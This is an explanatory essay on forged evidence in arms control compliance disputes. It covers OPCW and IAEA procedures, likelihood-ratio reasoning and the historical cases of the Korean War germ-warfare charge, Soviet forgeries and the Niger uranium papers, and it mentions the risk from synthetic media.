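# Forged and Fabricated Evidence in Arms Control Disputes, and the Threat from Synthetic Media

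## False evidence in disputes over treaty compliance

A compliance dispute is a disagreement over whether a state has broken a binding agreement. In arms control, these disputes usually concern things that governments hide, such as a stock of nerve agent or an undeclared uranium enrichment plant. The accused state controls the site, the records and often the witnesses, so its accusers rely on whatever evidence they can get, such as a leaked memo, a defector's account or a satellite photograph. Some of that evidence has turned out to be false. For example, forged papers about a uranium sale by Niger became part of the American case against Iraq before the 2003 war. Governments that have broken an agreement also sometimes dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

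Two verification bodies collect and weigh much of the evidence on treaty compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons.

### Who brings a charge and who weighs it

Accusations that a state has broken a treaty usually come from another state. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may ask the Executive Council, a committee of member states, to obtain an explanation from another member. The Council forwards the request within 24 hours, and the accused state has ten days to answer. If the doubt persists after 60 days, the accuser can ask for a special session of all the members. The accuser can also request a challenge inspection, in which OPCW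 inspectors visit any site under the accused state's control.

The treaty's drafters foresaw false charges. An accuser must supply the information behind its concern, and three quarters of the Council can stop an inspection they consider frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. After an inspection, the Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request one, and may consider making it bear some of the cost. These rules offer little protection against a good forgery, because the Council has only twelve hours to object, too little time to examine a document seriously, and the inspection goes ahead without a three-quarters vote against it. That default is defensible, since the visit itself tests the charge and the inspected state may shield sensitive equipment unrelated to the treaty. But a convincing fake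 could still be enough to bring inspectors to a rival's military plant.

A charge can also come from a verification body's own staff. In April 2020 the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team, which member states had created to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, attributed several attacks in March 2017 to Syrian government forces. According to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time the OPCW's secretariat had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. Some governments make their charges in public. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that he had provided hard evidence of Iranian plans for nuclear weapons and that the IAEA had not asked Iran a single question. According to Russia in Global Affairs, the agency's head, Yukiya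 Amano, replied that it took no information at face value.

Governments decide whether the facts that investigators establish amount to non-compliance. In its first report on Syria, the OPCW (2020) team stated that it had no authority to make final findings of non-compliance, which only the organisation's policy-making organs can make. At the IAEA, the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, makes the equivalent decision. The IAEA reported Iraq's non-compliance to the UN Security Council in 1991, and the Board later found North Korea non-compliant (US Department of Energy, 2021).

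False evidence can be aimed at technical staff or at the public, and technical staff are harder to fool. In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) expected the most capable intelligence agencies to judge fake video sensibly. They thought it would be more useful in an international crisis for inflaming public opinion, which could close off a government's options before anyone had finished checking the video.

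### Where the evidence comes from

The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) divides the agency's information into what the state declares, what the agency learns from its own inspections and analysis, and everything else, including open sources and information from other governments. False evidence enters each category differently.

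Declarations make up the largest share. In 2014 the IAEA was receiving around 700,000 entries a year in nuclear accounting reports alone. A state that wants to cheat can write false entries, but the agency compares them with records the state does not control. If one country reports shipping uranium abroad, the recipient should report its arrival. Staff also compare declared stocks of depleted uranium with a database of radiotherapy centres, because some medical machines contain the metal as shielding.

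Inspectors produce the second body of evidence. They measure material, take swipe samples, and install seals and cameras. An outsider would struggle to forge a sample that an inspector took and carried away, but someone can tamper with the site before the inspector arrives. Honest error is also a risk. When particles on a swipe do not match the declared activity, the IAEA first checks for a mislabelled sample, a laboratory mistake or cross-contamination, and then raises the matter with the state.

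The remaining material includes scientific papers, trade data, commercial satellite images and intelligence that governments choose to hand over. Third-party information is a very small part of what the agency holds, according to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*, but an accuser's forgery would normally arrive this way. The agency has found some of this information accurate and some of it "lacking in credibility". *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, a paper for an IAEA symposium, warned that disinformation could also compromise open-source analysis, including analysis of the scientific literature.

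The agency's rule is to validate every item before using it, and it follows up an outside tip by first approaching the state in question. A wrongly accused government can then point out errors, such as a wrong date or an office that never existed. However, a guilty government also learns early what evidence its accusers have and gets the first chance to call it a forgery.

The OPCW's investigators in Syria drew on a similar mixture of government information, witnesses, samples, videos and satellite images. They could not compel anyone to hand over documents or testify, and the Syrian government refused to deal with them.

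### Ways of falsifying evidence

Suppose that an imaginary state, Norland, stands accused of making nerve agent in a pesticide factory.

Forgery means making a document or record look as if it came from someone who did not make it. For example, a rival's intelligence service might type an order for artillery shells on a factory's letterhead and copy the director's signature. Fabrication means inventing facts in testimony, documents or data, as when a defector who never entered the factory describes its filling line. Alteration means changing something real, such as by adding a row of military tankers to a genuine photograph of the factory yard.

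Planted evidence is real material placed where it will mislead. Suppose someone pours a little nerve agent into a drain at Norland's factory the night before inspectors arrive. The laboratory will correctly identify the chemical, but inspectors may wrongly conclude that Norland made it.

These categories overlap, since a forged order also contains fabricated facts. Synthetic media (text, images, audio or video that AI generates or alters) can be used to forge, fabricate or alter evidence. In the Syrian case, the OPCW team received allegations that opposition groups and their foreign supporters were filming fake attacks, training civilians to imitate the symptoms of poisoning and medical crews to fake first aid, and deliberately contaminating sites. The team made staging one of its working scenarios, but found nothing to link the people named in the allegations to the incidents under investigation.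 It also observed that staging an attack with real chemical weapons would itself be a use of chemical weapons.

The last method is to dismiss real evidence as fake. Suppose that Norland's factory does make nerve agent, and a worker leaks a genuine video of the filling line. The foreign ministry says that AI generated it. Chesney and Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a guilty party gains from being able to do this. They argued that the dividend grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, because people who know that videos can be faked are more likely to doubt real ones.

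Some experimental evidence supports this. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, ran five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults on politicians caught in scandals. Williamson, in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, summarised the result: falsely calling a true story fake preserved more support than apologising or staying silent, but worked less well when there was video of the wrongdoing. Because the experiments tested voters rather than inspectors with a laboratory, they provide little evidence about whether a verification body would be fooled. They may be more relevant to the governments that vote on its reports. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno proposed that a false denial works either by creating uncertainty or by rallying core supporters, and an accused state also has undecided onlookers and loyal allies who might respond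 in the same ways.

### Authenticity and accuracy

An item of evidence is authentic if it is what it is said to be, and accurate if its contents are true. A real memo from Norland's factory director would be authentic but inaccurate if the director, wanting a larger budget, boasted of a production line that does not exist. A forged document may accurately describe a real weapons programme. Exposing the forgery removes the document as evidence but leaves open whether the programme exists.

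Authenticity and accuracy need different tests. An examiner can judge authenticity from a signature, a file's hidden data or the item's provenance, which is the record of where it came from and what was done to it. The strongest provenance is a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held an item, when, and how they protected it from tampering. Digital files can also carry a digital signature, a code made with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the data came from the secret key's holder and has not changed since it was signed. None of these checks shows that the contents are true, since a photograph of a stage set can carry a valid signature. To judge accuracy, investigators have to compare the contents with facts from elsewhere. The OPCW's team in Syria therefore assessed the authenticity of its material, the reliability of its sources and the value of each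 item as proof.

Forgeries are harder to expose when they are mixed with genuine documents. Chesney and Citron described an adversary who steals real documents and releases them together with forgeries. Each page confirmed as genuine then makes the forged ones more believable.

### Standards of proof

A standard of proof is how certain a body must be before it states a conclusion. The OPCW team in Syria adopted the standard of "reasonable grounds". It would name a person or organisation as a perpetrator only if it had enough reliable information, consistent with other information, for an "ordinarily prudent person" to reasonably believe that the named party was involved. The OPCW (2023) kept this standard in its report on the Douma attack and described it as the one that international fact-finding bodies consistently adopt.

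The team's standard of proof is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. The team likened it to "reasonable suspicion" and described it as consistent with the standards of criminal prosecutions, but its examples concern arrest and indictment, such as the test the International Criminal Court applies before issuing a warrant. The lower standard suits a body that passes its findings on to others for judgment. In its routine work, the IAEA likewise offers only "credible assurance" that states are keeping their agreements, on the ground that absolute assurance is impossible.

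Neither phrase sets a numerical threshold. Two prudent people could read the same file and differ over whether it gives reasonable grounds, often because they disagree about how easily someone could have faked the evidence.

### What one document can prove

Forensic scientists can make this disagreement explicit with the likelihood ratio. *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* (Fenton and Neil, 2021) defines it as the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help decide whether the hypothesis is true, because it was equally probable either way. Treaty investigators are taking an interest in such methods. *Chemical Forensics* (2026), a report by the OPCW's scientific advisers, has an annex on the statistical evaluation of forensic evidence.

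The ratio changes a prior probability, the probability before the evidence arrived, through a rule known as Bayes' theorem:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose analysts put the probability of a violation by Norland at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and then an incriminating document surfaces. If Norland is guilty, the chance of such a document surfacing was 0.2, since most secret papers never leak. If Norland is innocent, the chance was only 0.001, because forging a convincing one takes skill and few people would try. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 divided by 0.001, or 200. This raises the odds of a violation to 200 to 19, a probability of about 91%.

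If forgery becomes easier, and the chance of such a document surfacing against an innocent Norland rises from 0.001 to 0.05, the ratio for the same document falls to 4. The odds become 4 to 19, and the probability is about 17%.

| Chance of the document surfacing if the charge is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a violation, starting from 5% | Probability of a violation, starting from 50% |
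|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 200 | 91% | 99.5% |
| 0.01 | 20 | 51% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 17% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 5% | 50% |

The last column shows why the same document can convince one government but not another. A state that already thought Norland as likely guilty as not would reach 80% on evidence that takes a more trusting state only to 17%, and both would have calculated correctly. Some may wrongly conclude that Norland is 95% certain to be guilty because an innocent state had only a 5% chance of facing such a document, but this ignores how improbable the violation was to begin with.

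A more damning text raises the probability of guilt only slightly. A document that surfaces against an innocent state is either genuine, with an innocent explanation, or forged. Suppose forgery accounts for 0.049 of the 0.05 chance that a document surfaces against an innocent state. A text explicit enough to rule out every innocent explanation would remove only the other 0.001, raising the probability of guilt from 17.4% to 17.7%. The likelihood of forgery therefore limits what any document can prove. Even if every guilty state were certain to leak such a document, a 0.05 chance of one surfacing against an innocent state would cap the likelihood ratio at 20 and the probability of guilt at 51%.

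A very explicit text can count against the charge. Officials running a secret programme rarely put a full confession on one page, but a forger has good reason to. If such a page had a 0.01 chance of surfacing if the state were guilty and a 0.02 chance if it were innocent, the likelihood ratio would be one half, and the probability of a violation would drop from 5% to under 3%.

These inputs are all invented, and real ones are hard to get. Even for laboratory evidence, the OPCW's advisers noted that chemical weapons incidents are rare and reference data limited. An analyst estimating how often someone forges a state paper has even less data. Independent evidence can add to what the document proves, and a sound chain of custody can lower the chance that it is forged. If custody records lowered that 0.05 back to 0.001 without excluding genuine leaks, the same page would again raise the probability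 to 91%. But a real leaker often has no such records, because a list of everyone who handled a stolen document would identify the thief.

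## Cold War forgeries about Western weapons

During the Korean War, China and North Korea accused the United States of germ warfare. They backed the charge with insects, bacterial cultures and confessions whose origin no outsider could check. Evidence that emerged decades later indicates that Chinese, North Korean and Soviet officials faked at least part of this material, but the origin of some of that later evidence is also poorly established.

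### The germ-warfare charge in Korea

On 22 February 1952 North Korea's foreign minister said that American aircraft had dropped insects carrying plague, cholera and other diseases. His Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, supported the accusation two days later. In March Zhou said that 448 aircraft had spread germs over north-east China on at least 68 occasions in under a week.

Many people found the accusation plausible. Japan had used biological weapons in China during the Second World War, and the United States had then given the Japanese officers responsible immunity from prosecution in return for their data. The accusers invoked the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons, although the United States did not ratify it until 1975.

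China and North Korea would not admit neutral investigators. The International Committee of the Red Cross applied to both governments four times in March and April 1952, and neither replied directly. In July the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for a Red Cross inquiry. Chinese broadcasts claimed that the Red Cross only wanted to find out how well the American weapons had worked. Endicott and Hagerman, two historians at York University in Toronto who are the main scholarly defenders of the charge, reply in *Comment on Milton Leitenberg's article* that Washington's offer was less than candid, because the Pentagon had secretly allowed its Far East commander to deny Red Cross inspectors access to specific sources of information. That might have kept inspectors away from American records, but China and North Korea controlled the places where the insects had supposedly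 landed.

The two governments invited sympathetic visitors instead. The most influential were the members of the International Scientific Commission, which the Soviet-backed World Peace Council organised and the British biochemist Joseph Needham chaired. In a 669-page report published in Beijing in 1952, they concluded that American forces had used germ weapons against both countries. The biological weapons specialist Leitenberg (2016) points out in *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* that they did no field investigation of their own. At a press conference, a reporter asked Needham what proof he had that a plague sample came, as his hosts said, from an unusual swarm of voles. "None," he replied. "We accepted the word of the Chinese scientists." The bacteria may well have been plague, but without a chain of custody nobody could connect them to an American aircraft.

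Scientists in several Western countries objected that some of the insects do not naturally carry the diseases and would have frozen in the Korean winter. But Endicott and Hagerman found a Canadian government file, declassified in 1997, in which the country's leading biological warfare scientist privately called the evidence credible despite some anomalies.

About 25 captured American airmen also confessed, often in the vocabulary of the Chinese press, and retracted their confessions after going home. According to Endicott and Hagerman, they retracted under threat of court martial, which makes the retractions less persuasive without making the confessions more reliable. One airman said in 1996 that he had written his own statement, and that his captors kept returning it and asking for more until he seemed to have nothing left to add. A prisoner who knew nothing could produce a detailed confession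 this way.

### Twelve documents copied by hand

In January 1998 the Japanese newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* published extracts from twelve Soviet documents about the affair. The historian Weathersby translated them in full in *Deceiving the Deceivers* (1998), published in a Cold War history bulletin, and Leitenberg analysed them in the same issue.

Eleven of the twelve documents date from April to June 1953, shortly after Stalin's death, when the security chief Lavrenti Beria was collecting statements from Soviet officials who had served in North Korea. One official, Glukhov, wrote that the North Koreans, with Soviet help, had created "false areas of exposure" to plague and cholera, including two for the scientific commission's visit. The Soviet ambassador, Razuvaev, described false plague regions, staged burials and efforts to obtain bacteria from China. He wrote that an adviser had proposed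 infecting prisoners awaiting execution, and Beria reported that two condemned Koreans had been infected. On 2 May 1953 the Soviet leadership decided to tell Mao Zedong that it had been misled and that the accusations were "fictitious".

Scholars received only typed versions of handwritten copies, because the Russian Presidential Archive did not let researchers photocopy. The typescripts carry no seals, signatures or archive references, and Weathersby did not know how the copyist had chosen the texts. She still judged them credible because their details matched other sources and their contents were so interwoven that they would have been extremely difficult to forge.

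In *Twelve Newly Released Soviet-era 'Documents'*, Endicott and Hagerman (1998) objected to this provenance. They added that even genuine documents would not settle the matter, because Beria was using the affair to destroy a rival, the former security minister Semen Ignatiev, and so had a motive to obtain false testimony. They also argued that two faked sites do not show that every site was fake. They wrote that Chinese archives recorded plague in 13 places during February and March 1952.

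Weathersby had recognised the danger of false testimony, which Soviet security services routinely extracted. She believed the statements because the leadership acted on them, ordering its UN delegates to drop the subject and telling an important ally that his information was false. Endicott and Hagerman countered that Soviet delegates raised the charge again at the UN in October 1953, after Beria's fall. They were right that Weathersby had erred in writing that all three governments stopped in April. But Soviet delegates could have repeated an accusation that their leaders knew to be false.

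The statements also conflict. Glukhov wrote that Soviet advisers had set off explosions near the visiting scientists to frighten them into leaving. Five days later Razuvaev wrote that the scientists had not come to the North Korean areas and that the mines had not exploded. This contradiction suggests that the officials were not working from an agreed script, but it is also a reason not to rely on any single detail.

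More documents have since come out of Russian archives. In 2010 one archive published the full text of a telegram Mao sent to Stalin, dated 21 February 1952. The 1998 collection had included only a fragment of it. In 2016 Leitenberg obtained an agenda sheet and a register confirming that the Soviet leadership had discussed the allegations on 24 April 1953, as the copied texts indicated. He also reported that three former Soviet officials had privately vouched for the documents. These finds make a wholesale forgery very unlikely, but they do not confirm the wording of Glukhov's and Razuvaev's statements, which contain the most damaging details.

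### The memoir of Wu Zhili

*The Bacteriological War of 1952 is a False Alarm* (Wu, 1997), an account by the head of the Chinese army's health service in Korea, does not depend on Beria. Wu wrote that the affair began with a telegram on 29 January 1952 reporting insects on the snow around Chinese trenches. His laboratory found no dangerous bacteria on them, and an entomologist identified the supposed fleas as snow fleas, which appear naturally on winter snow. When Wu reported his doubts, the Chinese commander, Peng Dehuai, accused him of speaking for the enemy, but kept him in his post and told him to do a proper job.

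Wu then helped prepare the evidence for Needham's commission. Two lieutenants had found a mass of fleas in a woodland hut full of firewood, where the fleas could have bred naturally. The army wanted them to testify that they had found the fleas in the open. One refused, saying that Chairman Mao had taught him not to lie, until Wu's side persuaded him that the struggle against the enemy came first. The commission accepted the story. Wu also sent an assistant to the Chinese city of Shenyang, who returned with two tubes of plague bacteria, and Wu gave one to a North Korean health official. Wu was so frightened of failing that he told a colleague to inject him with plague if the evidence fell short and blame his death on the Americans.

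The memoir and the Soviet documents agree on an odd detail, that the bacteria came from Shenyang. Razuvaev wrote in 1953 that the North Koreans finally obtained bacteria in Mukden, as Shenyang was formerly called. Wu dated his text September 1997, four months before the Soviet documents appeared in Tokyo. However, a magazine published it only in 2013, after his death, and a postscript from 2005 mentions the Soviet files, so the two sources are independent only if the original date is right.

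Historians should also be careful with the English translation, in which the Communist Party's Central Committee tells Wu by telegram that the enemy "had not carried out bacteriological warfare", but that the scare could still help health work. Leitenberg called this telegram astonishing, since it would mean that the leadership already knew no such attack had happened. In the Chinese text the sentence is conditional: even if the enemy had not done so, the army could use the occasion to improve hygiene. The telegram shows that the party was willing to exploit a doubtful report, but not that it knew the report was false.

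In *False Alarm?* (2016), Endicott and Hagerman accepted that Wu described several faked exhibits, but they did not accept his conclusion. They noted that his own teams had found anthrax on leaves a few times, and that American military leaders had ordered a biological weapons capability "without delay". The orders they quote are about readiness, and they infer that the weapons were used in Korea. According to Leitenberg, the only agent the United States produced during the war was a wheat disease, and its first agent for use against people was not ready until the end of 1954, which makes their inference harder to support. CounterPunch (2021) drew attention to intercepted North Korean and Chinese messages, declassified by the CIA, about apparent germ attacks. Such messages are equally likely whether the attacks were real or imagined. Wu recalled nearly a thousand reports from Chinese units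 in two months, most of them from soldiers who had no reason to lie.

An army that had collected plague bacteria from American bombs would not have needed to fetch some from Shenyang. Endicott and Hagerman are right that one faked exhibit does not disprove a charge, but the faked exhibits count heavily against this one. Since no attack has been proven either, the accusation is very probably false. It is less clear how it started. Weathersby thought that nervous Chinese commanders at first believed their own reports. Leitenberg suspected a plan from early on, partly because a Hungarian journalist had heard that peasants saw Chinese soldiers placing packets of insects in the snow. The Chinese records that might settle this remain closed.

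### Active measures and forged letters

Soviet intelligence also spread forged documents about Western weapons. Forgery was one of the covert influence operations that Soviet officials called "active measures", along with front groups and planted news stories. *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987), a report by American officials, distinguishes active measures from propaganda, which openly reflects a government's point of view.

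The US Department of State's *Soviet Active Measures* (1983) describes in detail how the forgers worked. The idea for a forgery could come from Moscow or from a KGB station abroad, and KGB specialists prepared the document. Someone then posted photocopies to newspapers in plain envelopes, often with a covering letter from an anonymous official who claimed to be outraged by the contents. Photocopying made it easy to paste a real letterhead and signature onto an invented text. The forgers expected denials but calculated that these would never fully undo the first story. Some forgeries circulated only in private, so the supposed author often had no chance to respond.

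In April 1982 the Belgian left-wing weekly *De Nieuwe* printed a letter that Alexander Haig had supposedly written in 1979, as NATO's military commander, to Joseph Luns, the alliance's secretary general. The letter discussed a possible nuclear first strike and proposed "action of a sensitive nature" to "jolt the faint hearted" in Europe. Belgian television and radio reported it during a spring of anti-nuclear demonstrations, and the newspaper of Luxembourg's Communist Party reprinted it in May, after it had been exposed as a forgery. The State Department thought the forgery was professionally made, but noticed that it opened "Dear Joseph", whereas Haig habitually wrote "Dear Joe". The greeting is useful evidence only if someone has a good sample of Haig's real letters, and even then he might have been more formal on one occasion.

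A set of papers known as the "holocaust" documents, which purported to list American nuclear targets in Western Europe, circulated for much longer. They first appeared in the Norwegian magazine *Orientering* in 1967 and resurfaced more than 20 times in various countries. In September 1982, three Finnish doctors with no known communist ties treated them as authentic in a letter to Finland's largest newspaper, and that December the papers prompted questions in the city council of Graz, Austria. The State Department called them a doctored version of an American military planning document but didn't identify the altered passages. Governments find this kind of forgery awkward to refute, because publishing the original for comparison would reveal real military plans.

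Investigators can be more confident that a document is forged when they have the genuine original. In 1982 the aircraft maker Northrop invited prospective customers to watch test flights of a fighter. A forger replaced the addressee on one invitation with the commander of South Africa's air force, implying that the company was breaking the arms embargo against that country. The Paris weekly *Jeune Afrique* published the letter as authentic in November. The envelope, supposedly posted from California, had a 20-cent stamp, which was not the correct international postage. The following January the magazine printed Northrop's denial but declined to say who was right.

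Most of this information comes from the side that the forgeries accused. The House Intelligence Committee held hearings on Soviet forgeries in February 1980 and released a CIA study, which U.S. News & World Report's *Department of Dirty Tricks, Soviet Style* (1980) presented as the most complete disclosure so far. The US government then set up an Active Measures Working Group, led by the State Department, to analyse and answer such campaigns. Its members included the CIA, the Pentagon and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and it issued its first report in October 1981. Robinson (1982) told the White House in *Soviet Forgeries Field Manual* that in March 1982 the government's information agency had prepared a manual with ten case studies for its posts abroad.

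These officials wanted to discredit the documents and to blame Moscow for them, which required different kinds of evidence. A wrong stamp or a misspelt name can expose a forgery but rarely identifies the forger. To attribute forgeries to the Soviets, the State Department relied on similarities with Soviet propaganda and on insiders such as Ladislav Bittman, a former Czechoslovak intelligence officer who had described how his service prepared forgeries. Some exposures came from the press. The Athens newspaper *Vradyni* doubted a forged American letter about a possible Greek coup and attributed it to a third country's intelligence service. An Italian news agency identified a memo on NATO exercises as a forgery.

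### The AIDS campaign

The best-known active measure about weapons began in July 1983, when *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet newspaper in New Delhi, printed a letter attributed to an unnamed American scientist. It claimed that the US military had created AIDS at Fort Detrick, its biological research centre in Maryland. If true, this would probably have breached the Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States had joined in 1975. The Soviet Union had also joined, but was secretly running a very large biological weapons programme.

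The story attracted little attention until October 1985, when the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* repeated it and cited the Indian newspaper as its source, which made the story look foreign rather than Soviet. In 1986 Jakob Segal, a retired East German biophysicist, gave it a scientific form by arguing that researchers at Fort Detrick had made the virus in the late 1970s by joining a sheep virus called visna to a human leukaemia virus. A pamphlet with his argument circulated at a summit of non-aligned states in Zimbabwe that year, and newspapers in dozens of countries soon carried versions of it.

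Segal's theory was specific enough to test, unlike a letter from an unnamed scientist. Virologists compared the genetic sequences and found that the AIDS virus differed too much from both supposed parent viruses to be a combination of them. Researchers also found evidence of the virus in a blood sample taken in Kinshasa in 1959, long before anyone could splice genes.

Diplomatic pressure ended the official campaign. American officials warned that cooperation with Soviet scientists on AIDS research would suffer while the accusations continued. In October 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev complained to the US secretary of state, George Shultz, about an American report on Soviet disinformation, and Shultz raised the AIDS story in reply. A week later two prominent members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences disowned the charge in the government newspaper *Izvestia*, and Soviet media largely dropped it.

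In 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, then head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, acknowledged that Soviet intelligence had been behind the story. In a September 1985 telegram found in Bulgarian archives, the KGB described the campaign to a partner service and said it aimed to persuade people abroad that the virus had come from American weapons research.

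## The Niger uranium documents

In October 2002 the US embassy in Rome obtained papers describing a sale of uranium by Niger to Iraq. The IAEA exposed them as forgeries on 7 March 2003, twelve days before the American-led invasion. By then their contents had influenced American intelligence for well over a year, because a foreign intelligence service had passed on summaries before anyone in Washington had the papers.

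### What the papers described

The central document was an agreement, supposedly signed in July 2000, for Niger to sell Iraq 500 tons a year of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate that can be turned into reactor fuel or enriched for weapons. Estimates at the time were that one bomb required five to ten tons. The other documents were mostly letters on Niger's government letterhead. In one, which Loepp (2003) translated for the document website Cryptome, the foreign ministry told Niger's ambassador in Rome in August 2001 that the delivery of "U 92" (uranium is element 92) was complete.

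The quantity in the documents, 500 tons, was implausible. Cirincione (2004), in *Niger Uranium*, calculated that it was about a sixth of Niger's annual production. A French-led consortium controlled both of the country's mines and sold the yellowcake in advance to customers in France, Japan and Spain, who would have noticed a shortfall.

But the story also fitted a real visit to Niger by Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican in February 1999. American intelligence had reports from that year about his travel plans. When a later report mentioned the trip, analysts could confirm that detail from their own files, which made the rest more believable. Iraq told the IAEA that this visit might have given rise to the whole story.

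### How summaries hid the errors

The CIA circulated its first report of the deal on 15 October 2001. A second followed in February 2002, with the purported "verbatim text" of the agreement, and a third in March. All three came from one foreign intelligence service. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*, citing press reports, identifies that service as Italian. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted the story from the start because the French controlled the mines. The second report's detail impressed analysts at the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. When one CIA analyst asked about the source, colleagues in the agency's operations branch called it "very credible".

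A summary of a forged letter leaves out the letterhead, stamps, signature and usually the spelling mistakes. The reader sees only the claims, in the standard format of an intelligence report, and cannot compare the original page with a genuine letter. Translation has a similar effect. In a chronology attached to the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal*, the CIA acknowledged that the originals' errors of format and grammar, which it called "key forensic clues", were lost in translation.

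Someone summarizing a forged document may correct the forger's mistakes. One of the forged letters, dated 10 October 2000, had the signature of Allele Habibou as foreign minister, although he had left that office years before. The CIA's first report described an October 2000 message from the foreign minister to an ambassador in Europe, but it named the minister as Nassirou Sabo, who held the post at the time. If both accounts refer to the same letter, somebody replaced the wrong name with the right one before the report reached American analysts. An intelligence officer might have done this innocently while tidying up, but it would have removed one of the best clues to the forgery.

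Some errors remained. The February text referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The US embassy in Niger noticed that the report put the country's annual production at 4,000 tons, about 1,000 more than the mining companies declared. The embassy still thought the report was detailed enough to justify another hard look, partly because the officials' names were close to those it knew.

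Summaries can also make one source look like several. In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France had information, which it believed, about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. This looked like independent support until March 2003, when the Americans learned that the French assessment rested on the same forged papers. A report that repeats an earlier one adds almost no evidence once the first is known, so the French assessment should not have raised anyone's confidence.

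### Five months with the copies

On 9 October 2002 Elisabetta Burba, a journalist at the Italian weekly *Panorama*, gave copies of the papers to the US embassy in Rome. Her source wanted 15,000 euros for them, and she asked the embassy to check whether they were genuine. According to Loepp, Burba later wrote that she had already realised they were false.

CIA officers in Rome saw the papers but kept no copies, because the embassy was sending them to the State Department. An analyst in the department's intelligence bureau became suspicious almost at once. One companion paper said the ambassadors of Niger, Sudan, Iraq, Pakistan, Libya and Iran had met and agreed to form a joint military force called "Global Support". The analyst found such an alliance completely implausible, not least because it included both Iraq and Iran. The stamp of Niger's Rome embassy on this paper matched the one on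 the uranium papers, so the analyst suspected the whole set, a sound inference that required no knowledge of Niger's government.

The bureau offered copies to other agencies at a meeting on 16 October. Someone from the CIA's counterproliferation division apparently took a set and filed it in a vault, where investigators later found it. The CIA's weapons analysts did not ask for a copy, because they believed they already had the verbatim text.

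On 19 December the State Department made the charge public in a fact sheet that accused Iraq of hiding efforts to obtain uranium from Niger. The department's own intelligence bureau had asked for the word "reported" before "efforts", but the request came too late. The IAEA immediately asked for the evidence but did not receive it until 4 February.

On 13 January 2003 the State Department analyst emailed colleagues that the agreement was probably a hoax. The CIA's weapons analysts realised that they had no copies of the papers and obtained them three days later. They noticed some inconsistencies but did not think the papers were obvious forgeries, and sent them for translation. On 17 January, before the translation arrived, they told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that "fragmentary reporting" of attempts to buy African uranium was another sign that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear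 programme. They did not mention the doubts about the papers.

On 28 January President George W. Bush said in his State of the Union address that the British government had learned that Saddam Hussein had recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. No one in the intelligence agencies had asked the White House to remove the sentence, and the CIA's director, George Tenet, later testified that he never read the speech. Yet the previous October Tenet had personally persuaded the White House to drop a similar line from another speech. The agency had argued that the evidence was weak, that one of the two mines was flooded and the other was under French control, and that Iraq already had a large stock of uranium.

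The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had not examined the papers carefully enough to see obvious problems, even after the State Department's warning. The presidential WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, called the papers "transparently forged" in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) and described the delay in reviewing them as a major failure of the intelligence system.

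The analysts' best excuse is that they considered the uranium a minor part of the nuclear case, which depended much more on Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes. That explains why they were slow to collect the papers, but they kept repeating the uranium claim to senior officials in the meantime.

### What the IAEA found

When American officials gave the papers to the IAEA on 4 February, they warned that they could not confirm the reports and had questions about some of the claims. According to Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium* (2003), Jacques Baute, head of the agency's Iraq nuclear office, and his team saw within a few hours that the papers were fake. A senior IAEA official told the magazine that someone using Google could have spotted some of the errors.

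The agency also had better material for comparison. It obtained genuine correspondence from several parts of Niger's government and compared the form, format, contents and signatures, as its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, explained in the statement reprinted in CounterPunch's *A CIA Analyst on the Forging of Intelligence* (2003). The examination turned up errors of many kinds:

- **Names and offices.** Habibou was no longer foreign minister on the date of his letter. Other titles, of both people and government bodies, were wrong.
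- **Dates.** Besides the false Wednesday, the letter of 10 October 2000 had a mark showing that someone had received it on 28 September. Another letter, dated July 1999, mentioned agreements from the following year.
- **Law.** The agreement cited the constitution of 12 May 1965, although Niger had adopted a new one in 1999.
- **Letterheads, stamps and spelling.** The letterheads had flaws, the stamps were irregular, and there were misspelled words. CNN (2003) reported that the Habibou letter was on paper from a military government of the 1980s.
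- **Signatures.** CNN's sources called the signature of President Mamadou Tandja "childlike" and clearly not his.

Habibou had left office as foreign minister more than a decade before October 2000, but published accounts differ on the year. Prospect, which interviewed IAEA officials, gives 1989. CNN's sources said he had been out of office for 14 years by October 2000, which would mean he left in 1986. But 14 years before CNN's own report, in March 2003, is 1989, so the network probably counted back from the wrong date. The 1989 date is therefore more credible, though an official list of ministers would be better evidence than either account.

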